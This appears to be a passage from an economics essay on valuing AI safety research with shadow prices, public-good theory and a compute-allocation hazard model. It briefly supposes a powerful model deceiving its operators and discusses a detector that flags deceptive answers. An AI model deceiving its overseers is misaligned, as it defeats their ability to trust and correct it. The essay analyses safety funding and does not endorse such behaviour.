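Foreign exchange was also mispriced. Tariffs and import quotas raised the domestic prices of imported goods, so a dollar earned abroad could buy goods worth more than a dollar at home. UNIDO's method measured benefits in domestic consumption and marked up the value of foreign exchange, while Little and Mirrlees measured benefits in foreign exchange and marked down the value of domestic goods.

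Suppose domestic prices are 25 percent above world prices on average. A factory earns $1 million from exports and uses local goods that cost $1.1 million, so at market prices it loses $100,000. With UNIDO's approach, the exports count as $1.25 million and the factory gains $150,000. With the Little-Mirrlees approach, the local goods count as $880,000 and the gain is $120,000. The two gains are the same amount in different units, since $120,000 of foreign exchange buys $150,000 of goods at domestic prices.

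For goods that a country can trade freely, the shadow price is the world price multiplied by the value of foreign exchange. If a public project uses one more tonne of steel, the country imports one more tonne, so the domestic price of steel doesn't affect the shadow price. Planners liked this rule because it requires little knowledge of a distorted economy. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Trade Policies*, found that governments should use international prices for public projects even when tariffs are badly chosen, unless there is a quota or a constraint on the government's budget. Under a fixed quota, the extra tonne has to come from another domestic user.

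In a country that saves too little, a dollar invested is worth more than a dollar consumed, so a project that turns investment funds into wages has a cost that doesn't appear in its accounts. The value of b can therefore be negative even for a poor family.

Economists also disagreed about the discount rate. Arnold Harberger favoured the private rate of return, arguing that public investment is an alternative to private investment. Dreze and Stern reply that this holds only if public projects displace private ones, and that even then the relevant return is the social one. Others proposed the interest rate that consumers face, or an average of the two rates. Each proposal rests on a different assumption about where a project's money comes from.

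Another common suggestion was to raise the discount rate until the accepted projects just used up the budget. Dreze and Stern reject this because changing other shadow prices would also reduce the number of accepted projects. If a safety fund ran short of chips, raising its discount rate would cut projects with distant benefits, even those that use hardly any chips. Raising the shadow price of chips would instead cut the projects that use a lot of them.

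### The unit

A shadow price needs a precise unit. A chip available in 2027 is a different good from the same chip in 2030, or from one delivered only if a war breaks out. The unit is harder to choose for safety research, because the number of papers or researchers is a poor measure of what they achieve. Formal models instead measure safety knowledge by how much it lowers the hazard of a catastrophe.

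The analyst also has to choose a unit of value. The discount rate depends on this choice because it is the rate at which the unit loses social value over time. If the discount rate for consumption is 3 percent and the value of a chip measured in consumption falls by 20 percent a year, an analyst who measures everything in chips needs a discount rate of about 29 percent (1.03 / 0.8 − 1). Either unit gives the same ranking if the analyst uses it consistently. But measuring benefits in chips and discounting them at 3 percent would greatly overvalue distant benefits.

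### Weights for who gains

"Social welfare" has no content until someone decides how to compare gains to different people. In Dreze and Stern's framework, the effect of a small project on welfare is a weighted sum,

dV = Σ β_h × MWP_h,

where MWP_h is person h's willingness to pay for the project, negative if the project harms that person, and β_h is the social value of one more dollar for that person.

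One way to choose the weights is to ask how much society would give up to move a dollar from one person to another. A common formula makes the weight proportional to income^(−η). If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and if η is 2, it counts four times as much.

Analysts can also infer η from simple decisions. Suppose capital earns a return r, and the government discounts future welfare at a rate δ purely because it is later. In a basic growth model, the best share of income to save is

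s = (1/η)(1 − δ/r).

If r is 5 percent and δ is 1 percent, a government that would save 40 percent of income has an η of 2. Dreze and Stern warn that such inferences depend on the model and on whether the government chose well. They recommend showing results for several sets of weights.

Real taxes discourage work and saving, so even a well-designed tax system stops short of making a dollar equally valuable to everyone. This weakens the case some economists make for adding up dollars without weights and leaving redistribution to taxes. An analyst can also avoid weights by accepting only projects that harm no one, but very few projects would pass. Counting a project as good because the winners could compensate the losers is no better if they never do.

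Weights matter for AI projects because most of the profits go to private owners. Dreze and Stern calculate a private project's social return by adding b times its market profit to its shadow profit, where b is now the net social value of one more dollar for the owners. The earlier comparison of a capability project and a safety project, each costing $100 million, gave every dollar a weight of one. If the owners' dollars have a weight of 0.8 and each dollar they spend uses up a dollar's worth of resources, b is −0.2. The capability project's social return falls from −$10 million to −$16 million because its $30 million profit counts for less. The safety project's social return rises from $70 million to $86 million because its owner's $80 million loss also counts for less.

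### How the economy and the government respond

The shadow price of a chip depends on where the chip comes from. Suppose the country in the example had divided its stock badly, with 84,000 chips in the capability programme and 16,000 in the safety programme. One more chip would then be worth $4,364 a year to society in the capability programme and $7,500 in the safety programme. The third project still has $4.5 million to cover its 1,000 chips, or $4,500 per chip.

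| Source of the 1,000 chips | Shadow price per chip | Net social gain from the third project |
|---|---|---|
| Extra imports at $3,000 each | $3,000 | +$1.5 million |
| Capability programme | $4,364 | +$0.1 million |
| Both programmes, in proportion to their size | $4,866 | −$0.4 million |
| Safety programme | $7,500 | −$3.0 million |

The chip and the project are the same in every row, but whether officials should accept the project depends on how the government responds. They should accept it if they relax an import quota to make room for it, and reject it if they keep the quota and cut every programme by the same percentage.

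Dreze and Stern show that a shadow price has no definite value until someone specifies the "policy", their term for the rule that links each public production plan to a state of the economy. Chips often come from several sources. If the market price adjusts and distribution doesn't matter, the shadow price is an average of what the extra production costs and what other users lose, weighted by how many chips come from each. With 60 percent from imports and 40 percent from the capability programme, the shadow price would be about $3,550.

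The response also includes how the government raises the money. If general taxation pays for all projects, every shadow price already includes the cost of raising a dollar, so the analyst need not trace each project's funding. But if a law earmarks a levy on data centres for safety research, the analyst has to include that restriction and the levy's effect on compute use.

An analyst could abuse this freedom by pairing a weak project with a good reform. Suppose a safety programme wastes $5 million, but its supporters assume that the government will also move chips to better uses and gain $20 million. Together they raise welfare by $15 million, but the government could gain the full $20 million by making the reform alone. Dreze and Stern's remedy is for planners to make the best choice wherever they have real control, whether or not the project goes ahead, and to take everything else as it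 is. An adviser to a small grant-maker should therefore not assume that Congress will reform chip allocation in response to the grant.

A shadow price measures how much welfare changes with a small change in the quantity of a good from a given starting point, so it can mislead when a project is large enough to change the price itself.

### Prices in a badly run economy

Shadow prices exist even where governments choose badly. The first chip price came from an ideal allocation, but every price in the table came from a badly divided stock. To find those prices, the analyst needed only to know what one more chip would change.

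Dasgupta and Mäler (2001), in *Intertemporal Welfare Economics in Imperfect Economies*, extended this reasoning to decisions over time. They replaced the assumption of an optimal economy with a "resource allocation mechanism", a rule that gives the path an economy would actually follow from any starting stocks of assets. The path may include corruption, monopolies and poor laws. An analyst can forecast it, add up the discounted welfare along it, and repeat the forecast with slightly more of one asset. The change in welfare per extra unit is that asset's shadow price, which this literature calls an accounting price:

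p_i = ∂V/∂K_i

Here K_i is the stock of asset i, and V is the discounted welfare along the forecast path.

A simple case shows how the calculation works. Suppose capital earns 6 percent a year, people save a fixed share s of their income, and the government discounts future welfare at 4 percent. Suppose also that η is 1, so equal percentage gains in consumption count equally. Measured in today's consumption, the accounting price of one more dollar of capital works out as

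p = (1 − s) × 0.06 / 0.04.

If people save 10 percent of their income, p is $1.35, meaning that an invested dollar is worth 35 percent more than a consumed one. The country saves too little. The formula gives a best savings rate of one third, at which p would be exactly $1.00. Although the country is far from that optimum, the price of $1.35 is well defined, and it is the correct price for judging a small project there, provided that people continue to save 10 percent.

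Arrow, Dasgupta and Mäler (2003), in *Evaluating Projects and Assessing Sustainable Development in Imperfect Economies*, apply accounting prices to whole economies. They do not assume that the government maximises its citizens' welfare or that the economy is convex, a condition that rules out, for example, increasing returns to scale. They show that the same accounting prices can be used both to evaluate a policy change and to check whether welfare can be sustained across generations. In both cases, the analyst multiplies changes in assets by their accounting prices. If a country uses up $10 billion of one asset and builds $12 billion of another, both at accounting prices, its wealth has risen by $2 billion.

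For AI, a shadow price therefore requires a forecast of what laboratories and governments will do, even if regulation isn't ideal and laboratories don't cooperate. Two analysts with different forecasts will calculate different prices even if they have the same values.

### Market prices, corrective taxes and total value

Market prices equal shadow prices only if markets are competitive and complete, external effects are absent or fully corrected, and the government can move money between people at no cost. Dreze and Stern point out that even in a perfectly competitive economy without indirect taxes, market prices usually differ from shadow prices because they don't reflect who gains and who loses.

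A corrective tax is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit does to outsiders. Suppose that at the best allocation, with 64,000 chips in the capability programme, the programme's users would pay $6,250 for one more chip, and using it would cause $1,250 of expected harm to outsiders. The corrective tax is $1,250, and the shadow price of the chip is the remaining $5,000. An analyst who charged a project only $1,250 per chip would be mistaking the harm from using a chip for the value of having one.

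If the government imposes the tax, users pay $6,250, of which the chip's owner receives $5,000 as rent. This rent matches the shadow price only if the safety programme also faces the right incentives, so its owners would need a subsidy for the benefits they can't sell.

Total willingness to pay is the social benefit of all 100,000 chips together, which is $1,000 million a year, or $10,000 per chip on average. This average is twice the shadow price because the programmes put the first chips to their most valuable uses. It would be the right figure for deciding whether the country should have any chips at all, but it would overstate the cost of a project that needs 1,000 chips by $5 million.

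### Researchers and chips as inputs

The social cost of using researchers or chips on a project is the value of what they would otherwise have produced. For researchers, the project's salary bill is a poor measure of this cost. When people and chips are well allocated, the cost equals the value of their best alternative use, but otherwise the analyst has to work out what they would actually have done.

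Suppose a safety institute hires a researcher for $600,000 a year. The researcher would otherwise have worked at a capability laboratory, producing $900,000 of benefit for the laboratory and its customers and $1.2 million of expected harm to outsiders. If the researcher likes both jobs equally and every dollar has the same weight, the shadow price of hiring them is −$300,000. The hire therefore produces a social gain of $300,000 before the researcher does any safety research. The salary only moves money from the institute to the researcher.

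The result changes if the laboratory fills the vacancy. If it hires an equally good researcher from a drug company, whose work there produced $700,000 of benefit a year and did no harm, the capability research continues and society loses the drug research. The safety researcher's shadow price is then $700,000. If the laboratory has an even chance of finding such a replacement and the post otherwise stays empty, the shadow price is $200,000. An error in the replacement rate could therefore matter more than one in the salary.

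Chips work the same way. If a safety project takes chips from a large-scale fraud service, the chips' shadow price may be negative. But if the service rents other chips, the project instead displaces whoever would have used those. A safety project's inputs can also have a higher shadow price than those of a capability project of the same size, for example when its chips come from medical research.

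Dreze and Stern note that a negative shadow price makes it worthwhile, at the margin, to use more of an input than a project needs. Taken literally, this would justify paying capability researchers to do nothing. But if the government can leave a chip idle or ban the harmful use at little cost, it should do that directly. The chip's shadow price then can't fall much below zero, because leaving it idle is an option. A clearly negative price makes sense only when a project is the cheapest way to keep the input out of harmful use.

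Negative shadow prices also create a risk of double counting. If the estimated benefit of a safety programme already includes the slowing of capability research, including it in the researchers' shadow price counts it twice. Errors in estimating harm can compound too, because overestimating the danger of capability research both raises the estimated value of a safety project's results and lowers the shadow price of its staff, and each effect can improve the project's rank.

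## What "diffuse" means, and whether a diffuse benefit can have a price

When people call the benefits of safety research diffuse, they may mean that the benefits reach many people, arise through many causal routes, last a long time, or appear only in unlikely states of the world. The benefits of a single piece of research can be diffuse in all four senses. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that anyone can use to detect deception in AI models. The method examines a model's internal calculations and flags answers that conflict with information stored in the model.

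This detector benefits people who have never heard of it, because fewer deceptive systems reach the banks and hospitals they use. Developers can test models with it before release, regulators can audit with it, and other researchers can build on it. It may stay useful for years. Its largest benefit may come in a case that will probably never happen, in which a powerful model deceives its operators and every other check misses the deception.

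### Adding up everyone's willingness to pay

Unlike a chip, the detector is a public good, so millions of people can benefit from it at once. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson derived a rule for how much of a public good to produce.

Let person i have utility U_i(x_i, G), where x_i is private spending and G is the quantity of the public good, which is the same for everyone. Producing G costs C(G), and total resources are Y. A planner who gives person i the weight a_i maximises

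Σ a_i U_i(x_i, G), subject to Σ x_i + C(G) = Y.

If the planner can move money between people at no cost, one more dollar of private spending must have the same weighted value, λ, for everyone:

a_i × ∂U_i/∂x_i = λ

One more unit of G benefits everyone together, so the planner adds up its weighted benefits and sets them equal to its cost:

Σ a_i × ∂U_i/∂G = λ × C′(G)

Combining the two equations gives Samuelson's condition:

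Σ (∂U_i/∂G) / (∂U_i/∂x_i) = C′(G)

Each ratio on the left is one person's willingness to pay for one more unit. Society should therefore keep producing the good until the sum of these amounts equals the unit's cost. The weights cancel only because the planner can redistribute freely; otherwise they stay in the sum.

The rule also covers private goods. As James Buchanan observes in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, other people place no value on your bread, so the sum of valuations includes only yours.

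For an all-or-nothing project like the detector, the test is whether the total that people would pay exceeds the cost. If each of 340 million residents would pay $3, the detector is worth

340 million × $3 = $1.02 billion.

The country should fund the detector at any cost below $1.02 billion, even though few people would campaign for something worth $3 to them. This rule assumes that taxes don't distort people's choices (Bergstrom, 1993, *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*). If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy $1.25, the detector is worth funding only if it costs less than $816 million.

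The $3 is an average, and the benefit may be very uneven. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) points out that safety knowledge behaves like a public good, but the chips, money and specialists needed to use it do not. If a small developer cannot afford to run the detector, its customers get no protection, so the analyst has to add up the actual benefits and count those customers' benefit as zero.

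It is also hard to find out what people would pay. If residents expect a tax bill that depends on their answers, someone who values the detector at $3 has a reason to say $1. If everyone does this, the reported total falls to $340 million. Residents who expect to pay nothing may exaggerate instead. Samuelson described this problem in a passage quoted by Hammond in *The Economist as Social Physician*: "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it".

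### One country's residents or everyone

Suppose the detector also benefits 8 billion people in other countries, who would pay 50 cents each on average. Their $4 billion brings the total to about $5 billion. If the detector costs $2 billion, a government that counts only its own residents calculates a loss of about $1 billion, while an analyst who counts everyone calculates a gain of about $3 billion.

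People abroad may offer less only because they are poorer. If their average income is one-sixth of residents' and the analyst weights each dollar in inverse proportion to income, their $4 billion counts as $24 billion.

Even if a government counts only benefits to its own residents, their $3 should include what they gain when foreign laboratories use the detector, because a deceptive model built abroad can harm people at home. National accounting leaves out only foreigners' gains, which means giving those gains a weight of zero. According to Hammond, Samuelson did not consider choosing such weights a scientific task for economists.

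In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, revised Circular A-94, its guidance for analysing federal programmes, and Circular A-4, its guidance for analysing regulations. ExecutiveGov reported that the changes to A-4 covered the "spatial scope of analysis". CPAC, a conservative campaign group, objected to counting global benefits for rules whose costs fall on Americans.

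OMB withdrew the revised Circular A-4 in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In April, OMB director Vought (2025) restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94 in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. Under both older versions, analysts focus on benefits and costs to Americans and report effects abroad separately. An official ranking of safety programmes would therefore use the $1.02 billion and list the $4 billion separately.

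The world may fund too little safety research if each government counts only the benefits to its own residents. Suppose two countries would each gain $1 billion from a detector that costs $1.5 billion. If one country pays alone, it loses $0.5 billion and the other gains $1 billion. If they split the cost, each nets $0.25 billion. Each country does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the same pattern of payoffs for two people and a radio station.

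A cheap enough detector avoids this problem. If it costs $500 million, a country whose residents gain $1.02 billion would benefit from paying for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" to states that have enough reason to provide a public good whatever others contribute.

Even then, the country would spend too little on improving the detector. If benefits grow with the square root of spending, as in the earlier benchmark example, a government that counts a fifth of the benefit spends one twenty-fifth of what would be best for the world. Governments that count a smaller benefit would add no money, because the next dollar would bring their own residents less than a dollar of benefit.

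### Many routes, many years and unlikely states

An analyst combining several causal routes has to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Suppose deceptive models would cause an expected loss of $1 billion. Testing models with the detector before release would prevent 60 percent of the loss, and monitoring them after release would prevent 50 percent. Adding the two gives $1.1 billion, which is more than the whole loss. If the two checks work independently, monitoring prevents half of the 40 percent that testing misses, so together they prevent 80 percent, or $800 million.

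Monitoring accounts for $500 million of the $800 million if the analyst counts it first, but $200 million if the analyst counts testing first, so monitoring has no single share. The detector's value is the same either way. Credit for the research behind the detector is similarly hard to divide. If the detector needed both of two earlier findings to work, removing either one would lose the full $800 million, so adding the two contributions would count the benefit twice.

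For benefits that last many years, the analyst also needs to forecast how long the detector will keep working. Developers may change how they build models, or may train them in ways that happen to defeat the detector. Esposito and Zhang describe a similar decline in benchmarks, which become uninformative once the best models can answer the questions or the questions leak into training data.

Suppose the detector produces $100 million of benefit one year from now. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the present value is about $3.3 billion if that benefit recurs every year forever, and about $435 million if it shrinks by 20 percent a year. The present value therefore depends heavily on the rate of decline, which the analyst has to estimate before anyone has seen the models of the 2030s.

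The expected value of a benefit that arises only in an unlikely event is very sensitive to the event's probability. The $3 a head might come from a benefit of $3,000 per person in a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 instead, the detector is worth 30 cents a head, and the national total falls from $1.02 billion to $102 million.

People may pay more than this average to insure against a large loss. They may also pay to have something available that they will probably never use. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, called this "option demand" and gave hospitals as an example. Patients' fees don't include what a hospital is worth to people who stay healthy, and a laboratory's revenue would similarly exclude most of the detector's value as a safeguard.

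### The argument that safety research has no price

A sceptic could accept all this arithmetic for one detector and still deny that safety research in general has a shadow price:

1. A shadow price is the value of one more unit, so it needs a countable unit.
2. Safety research has no countable unit of output.
3. Safety research therefore has no shadow price.

A price needs a unit, but almost any consistent scale will do. If K measures the detector's quality and V(K) is the resulting social welfare, the price is V′(K). On another scale, M = f(K), the price becomes V′(K) / f′(K), but a small improvement dK counts as f′(K) × dK units. Multiplying price by quantity gives V′(K) × dK on both scales.

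For example, suppose the detector improves from catching 90 percent of deceptive answers to catching 91 percent, at the same rate of false alarms, and society gains $20 million. One analyst could record a gain of one percentage point at $20 million, and another could record a 10 percent cut in missed answers at $2 million per percent, but both would rank the project the same.

Analysts can also value a project without defining a unit, by comparing the world with the project to the world without it, but this doesn't produce a price that other project teams can reuse.

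The claim that safety research has no unit of output is right about papers, but Esposito and Zhang construct a unit for one kind of research output, the validity of a benchmark:

B = Σ ω_j × φ(θ_j − c) × (1 − z_j)

Here θ_j is the difficulty of question j, c is the capability of the best models, and z_j, between zero and one, measures how much developers or models have been exposed to the question. The function φ is largest when a question's difficulty matches the models' capability, because a question that all models pass or all models fail can't distinguish between the models. The weight ω_j reflects how much the question matters for governance.

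In their model, the random error in a benchmark score has a variance of σ²/B², where σ² is the variance when B is one. A benchmark with ten unexposed questions, each with a weight of one and a φ of one, has a B of 10. If models improve until five questions are useless, B falls to 5 and the variance of the error quadruples.

This unit still depends on the weights, and changing them can change which of two benchmarks scores higher. It also can't be compared directly with the detector's accuracy or with a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour. The narrower claim that no natural unit covers all safety research therefore still holds, which is why formal models use the reduction in hazard instead.

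Another reply to the sceptic is to price the research input or the reduction in risk. The input could be a million dollars, or a year of work by a researcher of average ability on a given topic. Risk has an obvious unit, a percentage point of probability. If spending I lowers the probability of catastrophe by R percentage points, then

value of one more dollar = price of risk × dR/dI.

The sceptic can answer that the whole difficulty now lies in estimating dR/dI, the effect of research on risk. Suppose reducing risk by one percentage point is worth $10 billion. A $100 million programme that lowers risk by 0.02 points is then worth $200 million, twice its cost. If it lowers risk by only 0.002 points, it is worth $20 million. A better estimate of the price of risk would not help us determine how much the programme lowers risk.

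That answer is correct, and it is a serious problem for anyone ranking real projects. But it doesn't support the sceptic's original conclusion, because if the link exists but is hard to estimate, the price still exists.

A stronger objection for the sceptic is that the link does not exist. History happens only once, so no experiment can show how much the detector lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and perhaps there is no fact to discover. The best response is that every shadow price rests on a forecast, and a forecast can include probabilities that express the analyst's judgement, which give the price a definite value. But a single outcome would hardly show which of two forecasts was closer, even if the prices based on them differed by a factor of ten.

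### Hard cases

Suppose a laboratory publishes a negative result showing that a popular approach to detecting deception doesn't work. The result doesn't improve detection accuracy, so a price per percentage point of accuracy would give it no value. But if five other teams would each have wasted $2 million on the approach, the result saves $10 million.

The finding that an approach fails could also be wrong. If there is a 1 percent chance that one of the teams it deters would have made the approach work and produced a detector worth $1.02 billion, publishing the finding loses $10.2 million on average, slightly more than it saves. The shadow price is still well defined if the unit being priced includes knowledge of what fails. To estimate it, the analyst needs to know what other teams were planning and how reliable the finding is.

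A safety method can also make models more useful. For example, businesses may give AI agents more responsibility once a detector is monitoring them. The detector is both a monitoring tool and a product of interpretability research. Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools among the safety work that developers can clearly separate from capability work, but they also warn that better interpretability could enable riskier applications.

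Suppose the detector prevents $1.02 billion of harm, gives users $300 million of extra benefit, and leads businesses to take risks that cause $500 million of expected harm. Its social value is $820 million. If the added harm were $1.5 billion, its social value would be −$180 million, even though the detector would be just as accurate. A single price per unit of accuracy would be wrong in at least one of these cases, which is another reason to enter each effect separately.

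**Some findings matter only if rivals adopt them.** Suppose there are three leading developers, and one deceptive model from any of them is enough to cause a disaster. Preventing the disaster is then a "weakest link" problem, which Blomquist and colleagues distinguish from problems where everyone's efforts add up and from "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough can serve everyone. Inventing a detector for deceptive models is a best-shot problem because it has to be done only once, but using it is still a weakest-link problem because all three developers have to do so.

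If the detector is worth $5 billion when all three use it and nothing otherwise, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of adopting it, its expected value is $2.56 billion (5 × 0.8³). At 50 percent, the expected value is $625 million. Helping rivals adopt an existing detector could therefore be worth more than making it more accurate.

Free publication may not be enough. States can resist sharing safety advances that seem to give them a strategic advantage. Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or leaving out sensitive details. Adoption may also depend on expectations, because if each developer adopts the detector only when it expects the others to, all three may adopt it or none may. The detector is then worth either $5 billion or zero, and its price is undefined until the forecast includes a probability for each outcome.

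### When the price itself is undefined

A benefit spread over many people has a well-defined price once someone has chosen how much weight to give each person, including foreigners. Dishonest survey answers make that price hard to measure but don't change it. A benefit that arises through many causal routes also poses mainly a measurement problem, unless the forecast doesn't determine how people will respond to one another.

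The definition can fail over long time spans. If the yearly benefit grows at least as fast as the discount rate, the discounted sum has no finite value. The definition also fails if the welfare function has no rule for counting people whose existence depends on the outcome. A detector that prevents human extinction would affect whether billions of people are ever born, and we can't determine how much those lives should count from what people alive today are willing to pay.

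A shadow price can account for unlikely states only if the analyst gives them probabilities and treats the possible loss as finite. Without probabilities, the analyst can't calculate an expected benefit. If the loss is infinite, every project that lowers the risk at all has the same infinite value, so the projects can't be ranked.

When the probabilities and losses are finite, the price exists, but past experience may be of very little help in estimating it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 percent likely if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 and 99.9 percent likely if it were 1 in 10,000. Observing such a decade would therefore barely help us tell which estimate is right, even though the detector could be worth ten times as much under the higher risk.

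## A derived shadow price for safety knowledge

Finding the shadow price of safety research normally requires two forecasts of the world, one with the research and one without it. In Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its compute, a short calculation gives the price instead, because Gan measures safety knowledge by how far it scales down hazard. Hazard is the probability per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

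### How the model works

Gan follows one laboratory through a "takeoff period". The period begins when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ends when a system outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this time, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

The laboratory's stock of compute, K, doubles every six months. A share x goes to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers:

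x + s + i = 1

Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. Halving the research share slows progress by about 30 percent at any given moment. It delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

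Here σ is the knowledge gained per month at the starting safety share of 5 percent, and y(s) shows how learning speeds up when the share rises. The hazard is then

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is state risk, the danger of having models of a given capability in use for a month. The term k(F) is step risk, the danger of training a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. If the laboratory slows down, it spends more months exposed to state risk but has more time to learn before building each stronger model. In the calibration, a year of safety research at the starting share adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

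If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is P = 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator chooses how to divide the compute at each date to minimize H, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than a fixed amount of services, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory.

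### The hazard still ahead

Suppose the laboratory gains a small amount of extra knowledge, ΔS, at time t, and nothing else changes. The extra knowledge multiplies every later hazard by e^(−ΔS), which is approximately 1 − ΔS. Let A(t) be the hazard still ahead, meaning the hazard added up from t until the takeoff ends at T:

A(t) = ∫ₜᵀ hazard(v) dv

The extra knowledge removes A(t) × ΔS of cumulative hazard. The shadow value of one unit of knowledge is therefore A(t).

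Gan derives the same result with optimal control, the standard mathematics for planning over time. The method gives each stock a shadow cost, which is the change in H from one more unit of the stock. For knowledge, this cost q must satisfy

dq/dt = hazard, with q(T) = 0,

because knowledge has no further use once the danger is over. Working backwards from T gives q(t) = −A(t). The minus sign appears because knowledge lowers H.

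The short calculation also works if the regulator has chosen badly. Like Dasgupta and Mäler's accounting prices, it applies to whatever path the laboratory actually follows, as long as the extra knowledge does not change that path.

At full speed, H is 1.386, so a unit of knowledge is worth 1.386 at the start. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which the laboratory crosses in about the last three months. The shadow value is therefore still 1.04 at month 15 and drops to zero over the next three months.

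### Dividing compute among the three uses

At the best allocation, a little more compute does equal good in each use:

W × (extra capability growth) = A × σ × y′(s) = ν × (extra services)

The middle term, the value of more safety compute, is the knowledge gained from a slightly larger safety share, σ × y′(s), times the value of that knowledge, A. On the right, ν is the amount of hazard the regulator could remove if customers gave up one more unit of services. On the left, W is the net value of a gain in capability. Faster progress brings better services sooner, but also brings step risk and leaves less time to learn.

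In the calibration, moving one percentage point of compute into safety for the first month reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.006 if the safety share is 5 percent, and by about 0.003 if the share is already 20 percent.

The same rule determines when to spend on safety. If safety research stays equally productive, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute changes each month at the rate

−2 × hazard/A − G − μ × dF/dt + 2r.

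G is the growth rate of compute, μ × dF/dt is the growth rate of service quality and r is the discount rate. Three of the four terms are negative:

- The hazard still ahead shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, so new knowledge has less left to protect against.
- A given share of compute serves customers better as the stock of chips grows.
- It also serves them better as the models improve.

Discounting works in the other direction, but its effect is small at 3 percent a year. With no other changes, compute growth and discounting would together lower the ratio by about 10 percent a month.

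If hazard follows its full-speed path and no minimum share binds, the fall in A would reduce the ratio by 44 percent by month 15, while growth in compute and quality would cut it by a further factor of 17. The main reason to spend early is therefore that customers have less to lose at the start.

In Gan's best customer-funded plan, the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to the 5 percent minimum halfway up the capability scale. Delaying safety research could be better only if its productivity rose by a factor of more than 3.16 over the takeoff as models improved. Even a tenfold rise, which Gan assumes for capability research, would not make delay better if hazard followed its full-speed path.

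### Why growth models recommend the opposite

Economists who study risk across generations often find that safety spending should rise over time. Gan contrasts the takeoff model with Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), in which society divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. If extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, society moves research towards saving lives, because a rich person gains little from one more dollar but has at least as much to lose by dying as a poorer one. Gan reports the same pattern in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020).

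Gan gives three reasons for the difference. First, the regulator's budget counts a lost unit of services equally at every date, even though services become more plentiful. Second, danger ends with the takeoff. Third, learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives, so a 5 percent share produces no more knowledge when the stock of chips is eight times as large. If learning instead rose with the square root of the chip stock, compute growth would no longer favour early spending.

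Gan's assumption that the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity is open to doubt. Gan cites evidence that a 1 percent cut in the price of language-model output raises short-run demand by only a little over 1 percent, which implies that extra services lose value much faster than a square root would imply. If the value of services rose only with the logarithm of their quantity, growth in compute and quality would no longer make a given customer share more valuable. That would remove the largest reason for spending early, and the best timing would also depend on how the customer share changed.

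According to Gan, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological progress can lower total risk if standing still is dangerous. In Gan's model, that danger is state risk. If safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as the model assumes, slowing capability research slightly would do more harm by prolonging exposure to state risk than good by allowing more time to learn. The value of safety knowledge is separate from the value of delay, although policies often combine the two.

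### From knowledge to probability

A fall in cumulative hazard is hard to compare with anything else, so an analyst needs to convert it into a fall in probability. Since P = 1 − e^(−H), removing a small amount of hazard lowers P by e^(−H) times that amount. At the start, the hazard still ahead is the whole of H, so one more unit of knowledge lowers P at the rate

H × e^(−H).

The table applies this to a gain of 0.01 in knowledge, which cuts all later hazard by about 1 percent.

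| Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Fall in probability from 0.01 more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.01 points |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.22 points |
| 63% | 1.000 | 0.37 points |
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.35 points |
| 99% | 4.605 | 0.05 points |

The derivative of H × e^(−H) is (1 − H) × e^(−H), which is zero when H is 1. The gain therefore peaks at a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. The gain is small when a catastrophe is unlikely, because there is little hazard to remove, and when one is almost certain, because the remaining hazard would probably cause it anyway.

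If one analyst puts the risk at 25 percent and another at 75 percent, their values for the same knowledge would differ by a factor of only 1.6. An analyst who puts the risk at 1 percent would give it less than a twentieth of either value. Converting any of these values into dollars also requires a price of risk.

When risk is high, one safety advance makes the next one more valuable. If the risk starts at 99 percent, a discovery that halves all later hazard lowers it by 9 points, to 90 percent. A second such discovery lowers it by another 22 points, to 68 percent. An analyst who valued the second discovery at the first one's price would undervalue it by more than half.

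### What safety spending achieves in the calibration

If customers pay for the extra safety compute and the shares stay constant over time, the service budget is large enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Moving the same sacrifice towards the start lowers it to 51 percent. If the baseline probability is 25 percent instead, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14 percent. The front-loaded plan removes about 49 percent of cumulative hazard in both cases, but it lowers the probability by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second.

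Extra safety compute could also come from capability research. The table breaks down Gan's comparison of the two sources for the case where safety already has 14.8 percent of compute. Services are measured in index units, and customers receive 31.3 units over a full-speed takeoff.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
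|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it later frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of those chips | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

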